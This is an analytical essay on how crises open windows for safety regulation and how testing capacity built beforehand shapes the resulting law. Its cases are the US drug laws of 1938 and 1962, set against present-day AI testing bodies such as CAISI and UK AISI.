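# Regulation after a crisis and the value of testing capacity built beforehand

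## Crises, regulatory windows and testing capacity

Governments often pass safety laws soon after a disaster. The United States tightened its drug law in 1938, a year after an untested medicine killed scores of patients, and rewrote its law on oil spills in 1990, a year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. Political scientists have a good account of why such laws pass when they do. On one view, the crisis largely determines when a law passes, but the capacity a government built beforehand, including its chemists, laboratories, test methods and records, helps determine what the law requires and whether it works.

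In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the London research institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect little international agreement on artificial intelligence until a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They argue that crises tend to produce some kind of governance, but that its quality "depends heavily on the institutional and technical preparation that precedes the shock". Their main example is the financial crisis of 2007–08. Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 group of large economies already existed and could act fast, and their experts understood how failure spreads from one bank to the next. The example is suggestive but not strong, because every major economy had a central bank in 2008, which leaves no major economy without one for comparison. Wilkinson and colleagues also concede that the success of the response remains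 in dispute. Cases where one country had the expertise and another lacked it would be better evidence.

### Policy windows and focusing events

The standard account of timing comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who interviewed people working on health care and transport policy. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, trace the multiple streams framework to his 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon described policymaking as three mostly independent streams. The first consists of problems competing for officials' attention. The second consists of proposals, which specialists develop whether or not anyone has asked for them. The third is politics, which includes who holds office, what interest groups want, and what politicians take the national mood to be. A policy window opens when the three meet, so that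 a problem has attention, a workable proposal exists and politicians have a reason to adopt it. A regulatory window is a policy window for safety law, a limited period in which a law that politics had blocked can pass.

Regulatory windows are short, which makes work done early more valuable. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can consider options from scratch, so solutions may have to exist before the attention arrives. They add that most windows close before anyone uses them. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the strongest proposals as thoroughly thought out, technically viable and easy to implement. Testing expertise could plausibly help proposals meet this standard. For example, a bill that forbids the sale of a drug until someone has shown it to be safe is viable only if someone knows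 how to test its safety.

Kingdon thought a window could open either when an indicator such as the crime rate shifts or when a sudden event makes everyone notice a problem. He used the term "focusing event" loosely, to cover disasters, powerful symbols and even a politician's personal experience. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and defined the term in a way that researchers could measure. Birkland's "potential focusing event" is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals that harm is possible, so a near miss can qualify. The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. He called these events "potential" because nobody can know in advance how much attention an event will draw.

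*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) credits the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 with ending a long deadlock in Congress and leading to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to spills. Television showed the rest of the country oiled wildlife in the Alaskan wilderness, and Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, suspects that the same spill in an industrial area would have shocked people much less. The deadlock also matters because it implies that Congress had been arguing about proposals before the spill.

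Many events draw attention without changing any law. DeLeo and colleagues cite school shootings in the United States, an issue so contested that rival camps flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem. They also report research suggesting that a single event tends not to open a window, and that experience has to build up over several. Birkland writes that focusing events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends, but "do not by themselves create new politics and policies". Advocates hurry to attach a ready proposal to the event while the alarm lasts, and their opponents try to delay it until people notice what it would cost.

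### What the tragedy story leaves unexplained

A simpler account is common in histories of regulation. Carpenter and Sin call it the tragedy narrative in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 drug law, and take their statement of it from the political scientist Lawrence Rothenberg. In this account, a dramatic event shows what an unrestrained market can do, the public is outraged, and elected officials respond with regulation. Rothenberg contrasts this with capture theory, which holds that regulation tends to serve the industry it covers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes its own past in much this way, calling the drug deaths of 1937 the "tipping point" on its page *How did the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act come about?*

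This account is often right about when regulation arrives, but it explains much less about what the regulation contains. Legislators who are angry about a poisonous medicine could ban it, prosecute its maker, require a warning label, oblige companies to run tests, or set up pre-market review, in which a public body examines each product before anyone may sell it. Any of these would answer the outrage, so the outrage alone does not explain which one they choose. The 1938 law also introduced protections against unlawful cosmetics and medical devices, which deaths from a medicine cannot explain.

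Government expertise is one possible source of the missing content, but there are others. Birkland describes how advocates present an event as a policy failure and then claim that their favoured measure would have prevented it. These advocates need not work for the government or know much about testing. DeLeo and colleagues add that the framing of an event narrows the solutions people consider. Industries also bargain over the text. Crediting a public laboratory with the shape of a law therefore requires evidence that the laboratory supplied something these other sources did not.

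The timing of regulation is also not fully separate from its content. Somebody has to collect the indicators that Kingdon had in mind, and a cluster of unexplained deaths becomes an argument for drug law only when an investigator identifies the drug. So a body that can find causes may help to open the window, as well as having something to propose once it is open.

### Capacity and authority

Testing capacity means the staff, laboratories, methods, data and access that a body needs to examine a product and judge its dangers. Ready capacity is testing capacity that exists before the crisis in which people need it. Authority is legal power, such as the power to demand a sample, order a product off the market or fine a company that refuses. An important form of authority is a mandate, which legally requires companies to test a product or submit it for review and penalizes those that don't.

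A body can have regulatory authority without testing capacity, or testing capacity without authority. The US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has both. N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA* describes how it crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. A ministry with authority and no laboratory could ban a product, but it would depend on the maker or on outsiders to learn which products deserve a ban. Staff at a laboratory without authority may know exactly what is wrong with a product but be able only to report it.

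For AI, the line between the two is less clear than the definitions suggest, because testing depends on access. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. A chemist can buy a medicine in a shop and analyse it, but an evaluator who wants to examine an unreleased model needs the company to grant access, and a company that does so voluntarily can later withdraw it. A body without legal powers therefore relies on companies' continued cooperation for some of its capacity.

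### The four uses of capacity

Testing capacity can help in four ways when a crisis comes, and an organization that does well at one may contribute nothing to another.

After a crisis, the most immediate use of testing capacity is to find the cause of the harm. Until investigators know which product did the damage and how, officials and legislators cannot tell what to withdraw or regulate. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, a shared understanding of financial contagion allowed a quick diagnosis of the 2008 crisis.

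The next task is to limit the harm, often within days. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world, locking computers and demanding payment. It hit more than a third of the trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service. Some trusts shut down their systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. Good technical advice in the first hours might have prevented some of that disruption, though nobody knows how much.

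The chance to shape the new law usually comes months later. Experts can supply a test method, a threshold, a draft clause, or evidence that a proposed rule would miss the danger. Evidence of their influence would be something specific in the statute that already existed in a laboratory or an agency file before the crisis. Testimony at a hearing is weaker evidence, since legislators hear from many people and ignore most of them.

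The last use of testing capacity is in carrying out the law, which can go on for decades. After the financial crisis, regulators began to score the world's largest banks, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital. Enforcing a rule like this takes people who can calculate the score and defend it to a bank that disagrees. Without them, even a well-written rule may provide little protection.

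### CAISI and UK AISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government's voluntary AI testing body. The Commerce Secretary re-established the US AI Safety Institute under this name in June 2025. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Neither body has regulatory powers, and both examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, with the consent of the companies that make them.

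In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for pre-release evaluations. By November, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports an executive order that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The older name is the right one for events in spring and summer 2026.

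The American centre receives $10 million a year, according to N+, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from early November, found it without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. Some public work continued later that month, when NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comment on a draft about measuring how much an AI system adds to what its user can do.

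Neither institute can keep a dangerous model off the market. Part of any case for funding them may be what they could do once a crisis had made a mandate possible. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare for that openly by giving such institutes formal crisis-response roles. CAISI's present remit is an awkward fit for such a role. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks as including both evaluating national security risks and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Still, CAISI could use the skills it builds now if its policy changed later.

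### The counterfactual test

Testing capacity built before a crisis made a difference if the safety law that followed would have been different, later or worse without it. The presence of an expert agency when the law was made proves little, because such agencies are often present when safety laws are made.

Someone other than the public laboratory might have found the cause. If a university chemist or the manufacturer's own staff would have found it a week later, the laboratory saved a week, which could have prevented many deaths but had little effect on the statute. The best evidence of whether the laboratory made a difference comes from places that suffered the same harm without the same testing capacity. This comparison can mislead, because a country whose politics favour regulation may build the laboratory and pass the law for that reason. Dated documents can help separate the two explanations.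 If a test protocol written before the crisis appears in the law afterwards, that is strong evidence that the earlier work shaped the law, though someone else might have written an equally good protocol.

Cases that ended in a famous law are also a biased sample. If most windows close unused, as Cairney and Zahariadis say, then there were probably times when a capable agency was ready but no law passed, and these are much harder to find. Passing a law also doesn't show that the law was good, since, as DeLeo and colleagues note, a new statute is not evidence that policymakers learned anything.

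Testing capacity built before a crisis could even make the resulting law worse. Experts who help to write a law may steer it towards the dangers they already know how to measure. NIST says that its centre will concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A law drafted in a hurry from the centre's methods would probably cover those risks fairly well, but if a different kind of failure had caused the crisis, the law could miss it.

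## Elixir Sulfanilamide and the American drug law of 1938

In 1937 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then part of the Department of Agriculture, could not stop a company from selling a poisonous medicine under an accurate label. It enforced the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, which banned adulterated and misbranded products from interstate trade. *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Lehnhard, 1973) gives the Act's narrow definitions for drugs. A drug was adulterated if it fell short of the standards in the official pharmacopoeia, or of the strength and purity its maker claimed. It was misbranded if its label misstated the contents. In 1912 Congress extended misbranding to cover false claims of a cure, but the government had to prove that the seller meant to deceive, which was extremely difficult.

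David Cavers, a Duke University law professor who helped draft the first reform bill, wrote the fullest early account of the law that replaced the 1906 Act. *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, his 1939 history of the whole campaign, describes the old FDA as a policing body that looked for violations after products were already on sale. It could seize goods through the courts and refer offenders for prosecution, but this was slow. The government spent $75,000 and ten years getting false tuberculosis claims off the label of a single product, which had started out as a horse liniment.

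The agency's chemists had been testing food and drugs since 1906, and by 1937 the agency had a field force of 239 inspectors and chemists. Much of its small budget went on checking fruit for lead and arsenic residues.

### The stalled bill

The campaign for a new law began inside the government in early 1933. Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*, describes a meeting between Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, and Rexford Tugwell, the new Assistant Secretary of Agriculture. Campbell came to explain a routine letter about lead on fruit, went on to the other failings of the 1906 Act, and left with permission to draft a replacement. FDA officials and the department's lawyers did most of the drafting, with help from three outside lawyers, including Cavers, who recalled that most of the ideas for the law's contents came from the FDA.

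Their instructions limited them to improving the existing system of policing. Cavers thought that a licensing system would protect consumers far better, but that Congress would never have accepted one. He also doubted that anyone yet knew how to solve the scientific and administrative problems of licensing the whole field.

Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician who had once run New York City's health department, introduced the bill in June 1933. It would have let the FDA act against drugs that were dangerous when used as directed on the label, and would have given the agency control over advertising. Medicine makers attacked it as a threat to self-medication, and publishers feared losing advertising revenue. Federal law barred the FDA from spending public money to lobby Congress, so its staff put together an exhibit of products the agency could not act against under the 1906 Act.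 One was Banbar, a weed extract sold to diabetics. The exhibit became known as the "American Chamber of Horrors", a name given to it by a reporter.

Copeland repeatedly rewrote the bill to keep it from failing. The Senate passed one version in 1935 and the House another in 1936, but the two chambers disagreed about whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) should regulate advertising. The House rejected a last-minute compromise by 190 to 70. The Senate passed a new version in March 1937, and the House had still not acted on it when people began dying that autumn.

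### The elixir

Sulfanilamide was a new and effective drug against streptococcal infections, and doctors had been using it safely as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the company responded. Its chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting chemical used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested it on animals or looked up the solvent in the medical journals, where earlier studies had reported that it could destroy the kidneys. In early September the company began sending out 240 gallons of the mixture in 633 shipments.

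On 11 October physicians in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported several deaths to the American Medical Association (AMA). The AMA obtained samples and wired Massengill to ask what was in them. Its laboratory identified the solvent, diethylene glycol, as the poison, and the AMA issued warnings through newspapers and radio. The FDA heard of the deaths on 14 October from a physician in New York, and one of its inspectors then confirmed that eight children and an adult had died. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* credits FDA investigators with identifying the solvent. Ballentine's account, which credits the AMA, is more believable because it appeared in the FDA's own magazine, which had no reason to credit another organization.

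By the time FDA inspectors reached Bristol, Massengill had already telegraphed more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors. The company had asked them to return the product but had not mentioned that it could kill. The FDA insisted on a second, blunter message and then assigned nearly its whole field force to search for the elixir. Inspectors went through thousands of order slips and questioned the firm's 200 salesmen, one of whom talked only after Texas authorities had jailed him. Some doctors hid what they had prescribed. In South Carolina, an inspector followed local gossip to a mill worker's grave, where his family had followed custom and left his medicines, and found a bottle that still held an ounce of elixir.

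The inspectors recovered all but about six gallons. Cavers wrote in 1939 that at least 73 people had died, and perhaps more than 90, while later accounts give 105 or 107. Junod cites an estimate that the full 240 gallons could have killed more than 4,000 people. Scaling up the deaths from the missing six gallons gives roughly that figure, so it assumes that patients would have kept drinking the elixir despite the AMA's warnings and the company's recall. The inspectors therefore cannot take credit for preventing all of those additional deaths, but they probably saved many lives, because a radio warning would not have reached everyone with a half-used bottle at home.

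The FDA's legal authority to seize the product was partly a matter of luck. "Elixir" meant a solution in alcohol, and this product contained none, so it was misbranded. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no grounds for seizure. The FDA's official notice, *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide*, records a guilty plea on both charges and a fine of $9,300, so the later prosecution was slightly broader than the usual story suggests. The 1906 definition of adulteration also depended on what the maker had claimed, so neither charge required the government to show that the product was poisonous. Junod puts the total fine at about $26,000, the largest ever under the Act. Time magazine reported that victims' families had collected more than $150,000 in damages, so private lawsuits cost the company far more than the fine did.

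### The AMA's laboratory and its voluntary review

The AMA could analyse the elixir quickly because it had been examining medicines for decades. In 1905 it set up the Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry to review products that manufacturers chose to submit. The Council published a list of the drugs it accepted, and the AMA's journal refused advertisements for drugs the Council rejected, so firms had a commercial reason to take part. Massengill never submitted the elixir and could sell it nationwide without the Council's approval. Any voluntary review has this weakness, because careful firms are more likely to submit their products than careless ones.

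The poison was also fairly easy to identify. Watkins knew which solvent he had used, and the FDA's inspectors would probably have learned it from him or from the company's records soon after they arrived. *Drugs that will take little lives* (Gaw, 2015) describes the animal tests that the pharmacologist Eugene Geiling and his student Frances Kelsey then ran in Chicago, which confirmed that the solvent, not the sulfanilamide, had killed people. The AMA's speed probably mattered much more for patients still taking the medicine than for the statute.

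The power to review new drugs went to the FDA, although the AMA had identified the poison. The AMA could publish a warning but could not seize a bottle or prosecute anyone. It had also shown little interest in the reform bill. At the hearings of December 1933 it only filed a brief complaining about the bill's rule-making powers, and at the next hearings its representative gave what Cavers considered tepid support. The FDA had inspectors, access to the courts and a bill already before Congress, so it was the most readily available choice for legislators who wanted a public body to examine medicines.

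### What the deaths changed in the bill

Cavers traced the drug provisions from draft to draft, so readers can tell which were already in the bill before the deaths and which were added afterward.

| Subject | Copeland's bill, June 1933 | Senate bill, March 1937 | Act, June 1938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous drugs | Illegal if dangerous when used as labelled | Illegal if dangerous when used as labelled or advertised | Illegal if dangerous when used as labelled |
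| New drugs | No review before sale | No review before sale | Application with safety data before sale |
| Ingredients of drugs outside the official compendia | Full formula on the label | Active ingredients, with amounts for 19 named drugs | Active ingredients, with amounts for 19 named drugs |
| Advertising | Under the FDA | Under the FDA | Left to the FTC |

Most of the Act's protection against bad medicines therefore came from the old bill. The big addition was the review of new drugs, and Cavers held the deaths "directly responsible" for it. He also thought the disaster could well have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier bills. Under those bills, the FDA would have had a proper reason to seize the elixir, but only after someone noticed that it was killing people.

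The new clause started with an official account of the deaths. On 16 and 18 November 1937 the Senate and the House passed resolutions asking the Agriculture Secretary, Henry Wallace, for a report on the deaths. According to Gaw, Wallace's report presented them as avoidable under a better law. It included a letter to President Roosevelt from Maisie Nidiffer, whose six-year-old daughter Joan had died, and a photograph of the girl. In January 1938 the journal *California and Western Medicine* reprinted the report as *Elixir Sulfanilamide—Massengill* (1938). The editors directed readers to a list of members of Congress they could write to in favour of a stronger law.

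Gaw says that the stalled bill was rewritten on the basis of this report, though the legislative record shows a few more steps. Copeland first introduced a separate bill, S. 3073, in the short special session that autumn. It would have barred any drug "not generally recognized as safe" from interstate trade until the Secretary had found that it was not unsafe. Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky introduced a fuller version in the House. The Senate passed Copeland's bill without debate in May 1938, but a House committee put Chapman's version into the main bill, with minor changes, and that text became law.

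### How the sixty-day rule worked

Under the Act, a company that wanted to sell a new drug had to apply to the government. The application had to include full reports of the drug's safety tests, a list of its components, its composition, a description of how the company made it, and the proposed labelling. The government could also demand samples. Unless the Secretary, who then oversaw the FDA, refused the application, it took effect automatically 60 days after filing and the company could start selling the drug. The Secretary could extend the period to 180 days if the agency needed longer to study the drug.

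The Secretary could refuse an application after a hearing if the safety tests were inadequate, if they showed the drug to be unsafe or failed to show that it was safe, if the manufacturing process could not maintain the drug's standards, or if there was too little information to judge. A lack of evidence therefore counted against the applicant, whereas the government still had to prove that medicines already on the market were dangerous. A company could appeal a refusal in court, but the judges had to accept the Secretary's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them. The Secretary could exempt new drugs that qualified experts were using only in experiments.

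Under Copeland's bill, S. 3073, a company had to wait for a finding in its favour, so a drug would have stayed off the market if an overworked agency did nothing. Under the final Act, the same inaction would have let the drug through. No official had to approve a drug, so *Part II*, a short official history by the FDA, overstates the case when it says the law "mandated pre-market approval". The protection depended on the agency having scientists who could read an application, see what was missing and object in time.

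An application for the elixir would have been easy to refuse because it would have named diethylene glycol and contained no safety tests. Either fact should have alarmed a competent reader. Later cases were harder, including thalidomide, against which Kelsey used these powers after she joined the FDA. The Act did not require companies to prove that a drug worked, though Lehnhard notes that the FDA considered effectiveness when it judged safety. The clause took effect when Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June 1938, and most of the other provisions took effect a year later.

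### Who shaped the clause

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, the political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin argue that officials framed the tragedy and shaped the clause written in response. In their account, the deaths could have been explained in several ways. Samuel Massengill, who owned the company, insisted that "there was no error in the manufacture of the product" and that nobody could have foreseen the result. Others could have blamed one careless chemist or a misleading label. Officials blamed the deaths on a gap in the law, which allowed companies to sell new medicines without testing them.

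Campbell's public statement is good evidence of this framing. He called the misbranding charge "technical and trivial" and connected the elixir with earlier harm from other drugs, including dinitrophenol, which had blinded and killed people, and cinchophen, which had damaged patients' livers. Knowing about these cases allowed him to present one company's mistake as part of a pattern. However, he asked for a law requiring medicines to be safe when used as directed, which was close to what the pending bill already said. He did not spell out the application procedure that Congress eventually adopted.

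The FDA also had a way to influence the bill's wording. Cavers reports that Copeland consulted the agency constantly about amendments and that the House committee did so less, mostly through C. W. Crawford, the head of enforcement. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's later book on the FDA, describes a similar pattern over a longer period, with officials using opportunities to expand their influence. None of this proves who wrote the new-drug clause. Cavers does not name its author, and he admits to being a biased judge of a campaign he took part in. His account of the drafts also contains no version of the clause from before the deaths. The FDA seems to have contributed experienced people who had access to the sponsors and could help produce a workable clause within months, rather than a clause written in advance.

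The Act's provisions on food dyes have a much clearer link to earlier laboratory work. Years before 1938, the FDA had developed a working system for certifying batches of coal-tar dyes for food, without any statutory authority. The Act turned that practice into law and banned uncertified dyes from food, although the elixir deaths had nothing to do with dyes.

The pending bill explains much of the rest. Cavers believed that some new law was likely throughout the five years and that the real fight was over how strong it would be. Junod is less sure that the bill would have passed without public support, and credits horror at the deaths with pushing it through. The House's inaction during 1937 fits either view. At the least, the bill, largely written by the FDA, gave Congress something to attach the new clause to. But it cannot explain the clause itself, which went beyond what the bill's drafters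 had thought possible in 1933.

Women's organizations were the bill's most reliable supporters outside government. Cavers called their work "intelligent, persistent, and effective", and in 1937 fourteen national groups prepared a detailed criticism of the weakened Senate bill. Junod thinks they were essential to protecting the bill's consumer provisions. They probably did more than the FDA could to make a weak law politically damaging, since the agency could not lobby. But it is not obvious that they would have supplied the list of data a manufacturer had to submit, or the grounds for refusing an application.

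The press is a weaker candidate. Newspapers carried the warnings about the elixir and printed Joan Nidiffer's photograph, and the FDA's official history credits public outcry with reshaping the drug provisions and pushing the bill through Congress. But Cavers, writing within months of the bill's passage, recalled that it "never became the object of widespread public attention". He found only one front-page mention of it in the *New York Times* in five years, about a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Both accounts can be true if people were horrified by the deaths but heard little about the legislation. Junod also found, but does not vouch for, a story in the papers of Ruth Lamb, the FDA's education officer, that rumours of a film starring Shirley Temple as a victim had alarmed one of the last opponents in Congress.

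Industry bargaining shaped much of the Act even after the deaths. In January 1938, about three months after the recall, the House voted 107 to 10 to strengthen the FTC's powers over false advertising. The FDA had wanted that job since 1933, and the vote ended its chances of getting it. That spring, apple growers who disliked federal limits on pesticide residues persuaded a House committee to make the FDA's regulations much easier to block in court. Wallace replied that keeping the 1906 Act would be better than passing the bill with that provision. The growers won the vote in the House, and negotiators from the two chambers then softened the provision enough to save the bill.

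The new-drug clause met no comparable opposition. Medicine makers may have been reluctant to defend untested drugs that winter because their businesses depended on public trust. They may also have preferred automatic clearance after sixty days to Copeland's original plan, though Cavers does not say who asked for the change. Either way, outrage and expertise together got the FDA further on new drugs than on advertising, where the agency was just as prepared but the industries had more at stake.

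Without the FDA, the deaths would probably still have led to some federal response. Congress had other bills to choose from, including one written by a committee of the drug trade and others by lawyers for trade associations. Even before the deaths, Cavers had seen a real risk that one of these bills would pass. If Congress had relied on them, it might well have banned the solvent or tightened the labelling rules and left companies to decide whether to test new drugs.

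## Thalidomide and the American drug amendments of 1962

Frances Kelsey, who as a student had helped confirm what made Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonous, joined the FDA in 1960. A month later she received an application for thalidomide, a mild sedative developed in Germany. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* describes the application as four thick volumes from the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati, which wanted to sell the drug as Kevadon. Companies were already selling it in about two dozen other countries, and doctors often prescribed it to pregnant women for morning sickness.

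The FDA had only seven full-time and four part-time reviewers, including Kelsey, for all new drugs in the United States, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). A chemist and a pharmacologist examined Kevadon with her. Under the 1938 Act, Merrell could begin selling the drug after sixty days unless the agency objected.

### How Kelsey held up the application

Merrell relied on doctors' anecdotes as evidence of safety, but Kelsey expected clinical data. She showed the application to her husband, a pharmacologist at the National Institutes of Health. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, he called one section "meaningless pseudoscientific jargon". He also noticed a claim that thalidomide had no lethal dose, which he said was true of no other substance.

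When the sixty days ran out, Kelsey asked Merrell for better evidence. According to WETA, she did not necessarily think the drug was unsafe at that point, only that the company had not shown it to be safe. Inadequate safety tests were enough to refuse a new drug, although Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* claims that she had to prove it unsafe. This rule mattered because in the autumn of 1960 Kelsey had no evidence that thalidomide harmed anyone.

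The Act allowed at most 180 days for a decision, yet the review lasted more than fourteen months. The FDA could treat an application without adequate safety data as incomplete, and the review period restarted when the company sent more. Kelsey rejected a second set of studies as flawed and insufficient. Joseph Murray, who handled the application for Merrell, resented the delays. Kelsey said she understood his frustration but that the decision to release a drug belonged to the FDA.

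In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful form of nerve damage, after long use of thalidomide. By May she was also worried about the drug's use in pregnancy, according to KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019). The article quotes her memo of 26 September, which records that she told Murray she was worried about a possible effect on the fetus and about the lack of any mention of objective findings on the nerve damage. Murray wanted to have Kevadon on sale by Christmas and asked whether he could settle the changes to the brochures by phone.

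The evidence of birth defects came from Germany. On 29 November the German manufacturer, Grünenthal, told Merrell that it was withdrawing thalidomide there, and Murray phoned Kelsey the next day. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* recounts that he told her he hoped the birth defects were a coincidence, and that Merrell left its application open. The company withdrew the application in March 1962.

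The FDA therefore never formally rejected thalidomide, as the Cato Institute (2024) points out, although *1938--The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1981), an article in the agency's own magazine, FDA Consumer, credits Kelsey with refusing approval. The Cato Institute adds that the agency might well have approved the drug in the end. This is plausible, because although Kelsey's September memo raised the right danger, she and Murray were still discussing what the brochures should say, and the two sides might have settled on a warning about pregnancy. Her review delayed approval until investigators in Germany had found the cause.

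### Pills given out for investigation

The 1938 Act kept thalidomide off the American market, but American patients still received it. Companies could send unapproved drugs to "qualified" investigators for testing, and the government hardly supervised the tests. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 essay on drug regulation, reports that 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients, of whom 624 were reportedly pregnant. No law required doctors to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

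Ten women who took these American tablets in the first three months of pregnancy gave birth to babies with deformities. The figure leaves out women who obtained thalidomide abroad, and because records were kept so casually, it may also have missed some who took it at home. It is still far smaller than the thousands of cases in Europe, mostly because Kelsey kept the drug off ordinary sale. But she had no comparable power over the tablets that Merrell was handing out while she waited for its data.

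Seidman attributes the narrow escape to luck and to more courage than any system should count on. A less stubborn reviewer could have let the sixty days pass.

### Kefauver's bill

The 1962 amendments began as an inquiry into drug prices. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had already gone after monopolies in steel, cars and banking, according to Wilkening (2021), when his antitrust subcommittee opened its hearings on the cost of medicines in 1959.

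Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, summarizes the case that critics of the industry made there. They argued that a company could patent a slight variation on an existing drug, promote it with exaggerated claims and charge a high price, because busy doctors had few other sources of information. A former medical director of a drug company told the subcommittee that most industries have to live off their successes, while drug firms "market so many of their failures". Kefauver concluded that it would be cheaper for the government to check these claims in advance than for patients to find out by experience. Effectiveness was therefore part of his argument about prices well before anyone in Congress discussed birth defects.

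By the summer of 1962 the Senate Judiciary Committee had removed the patent proposals from Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill and weakened much of the rest. Then, in July, Morton Mintz of the *Washington Post* published a story about Frances Kelsey, the FDA "heroine" who had kept thalidomide off the market. Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)* reports that Kefauver's subcommittee gave Mintz the story, which he confirmed with the FDA. Daniel Carpenter calls it "a carefully timed leak" meant to influence the bill. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal on 7 August. Congress passed a strengthened bill, which Kennedy signed on 10 October, according to RAPS's *FDA Marks Half Century of Regulation*. The law is known as the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, after Kefauver and Representative Oren Harris.

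Under Birkland's definition, policymakers and the public learn of a focusing event at almost the same time. Thalidomide fits this definition poorly because the FDA had known about the German withdrawal for nearly eight months before the *Post* story appeared. New regulation became possible when a senator whose bill was in trouble found a way to get people's attention. Peltzman doubts that Congress would have passed the law without thalidomide, and the sequence of events supports his view.

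It is less clear that the law depended on Kelsey. If the FDA had allowed thalidomide onto the market in late 1960, the United States would probably have had its own disaster within a year or so, and Congress would have had even more reason to act. But Congress would then have been responding to a failure of FDA review, and might have thought harder about whether to give the agency more power. Kelsey's success made the FDA the obvious agency to give that power to.

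### What the amendments required

The amendments barred a company from selling a new drug until the FDA had approved it as safe and effective for its intended use. Copeland had proposed a similar requirement for safety after the elixir deaths. A drug could no longer reach the market because an overworked reviewer had failed to act.

To prove effectiveness, a company had to supply "substantial evidence", which the statute defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including clinical investigations, by qualified experts. In a controlled trial, researchers compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not, so that they don't credit the drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway. Testimonials from doctors were no longer enough. Companies could advertise only the effects they had demonstrated to the FDA, and their advertisements had to summarize side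 effects.

The law also brought human trials under federal control. Before giving a new drug to people, a company had to send the FDA the results of its laboratory and animal tests together with a plan for the trial. The agency could order changes or stop the trial if the drug seemed unsafe or ineffective. Seidman notes that the rules required participants' consent.

A less famous clause of the 1962 amendments, on antibiotic testing, has the clearest roots in the FDA's own laboratories. In 1943 the War Production Board asked the agency to test every batch of penicillin made for the armed forces. According to Lehnhard, Congress made this testing a legal requirement for civilian penicillin in 1945, added a few other antibiotics over the next four years, and extended the requirement to all antibiotics for human use in 1962. As with food dyes in 1938, testing began before the law required it.

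### A safety failure and a test of effectiveness

Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so a requirement to prove effectiveness would not have kept it off the market. The 1938 Act had already required evidence of safety. The Cato Institute quotes two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who also argue that the 1962 amendments would not have stopped thalidomide. One of their reasons is that a laboratory might have had to test exactly the right strain of rodent to see the damage.

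This criticism is justified for the effectiveness clause but too harsh on the law as a whole. The new controls on human trials addressed the way the drug had reached 20,000 Americans. They could not guarantee that anyone would spot the danger to a fetus, but they would have required Merrell to show the FDA a plan for its trials, and the FDA could have objected to giving an untested sedative to pregnant women. Positive approval addressed another weakness exposed by the case, the reliance on one reviewer's persistence. The effectiveness clause had little to do with the disaster. It was included mainly because it was already in Kefauver's bill, though it gained majority support because of the disaster.

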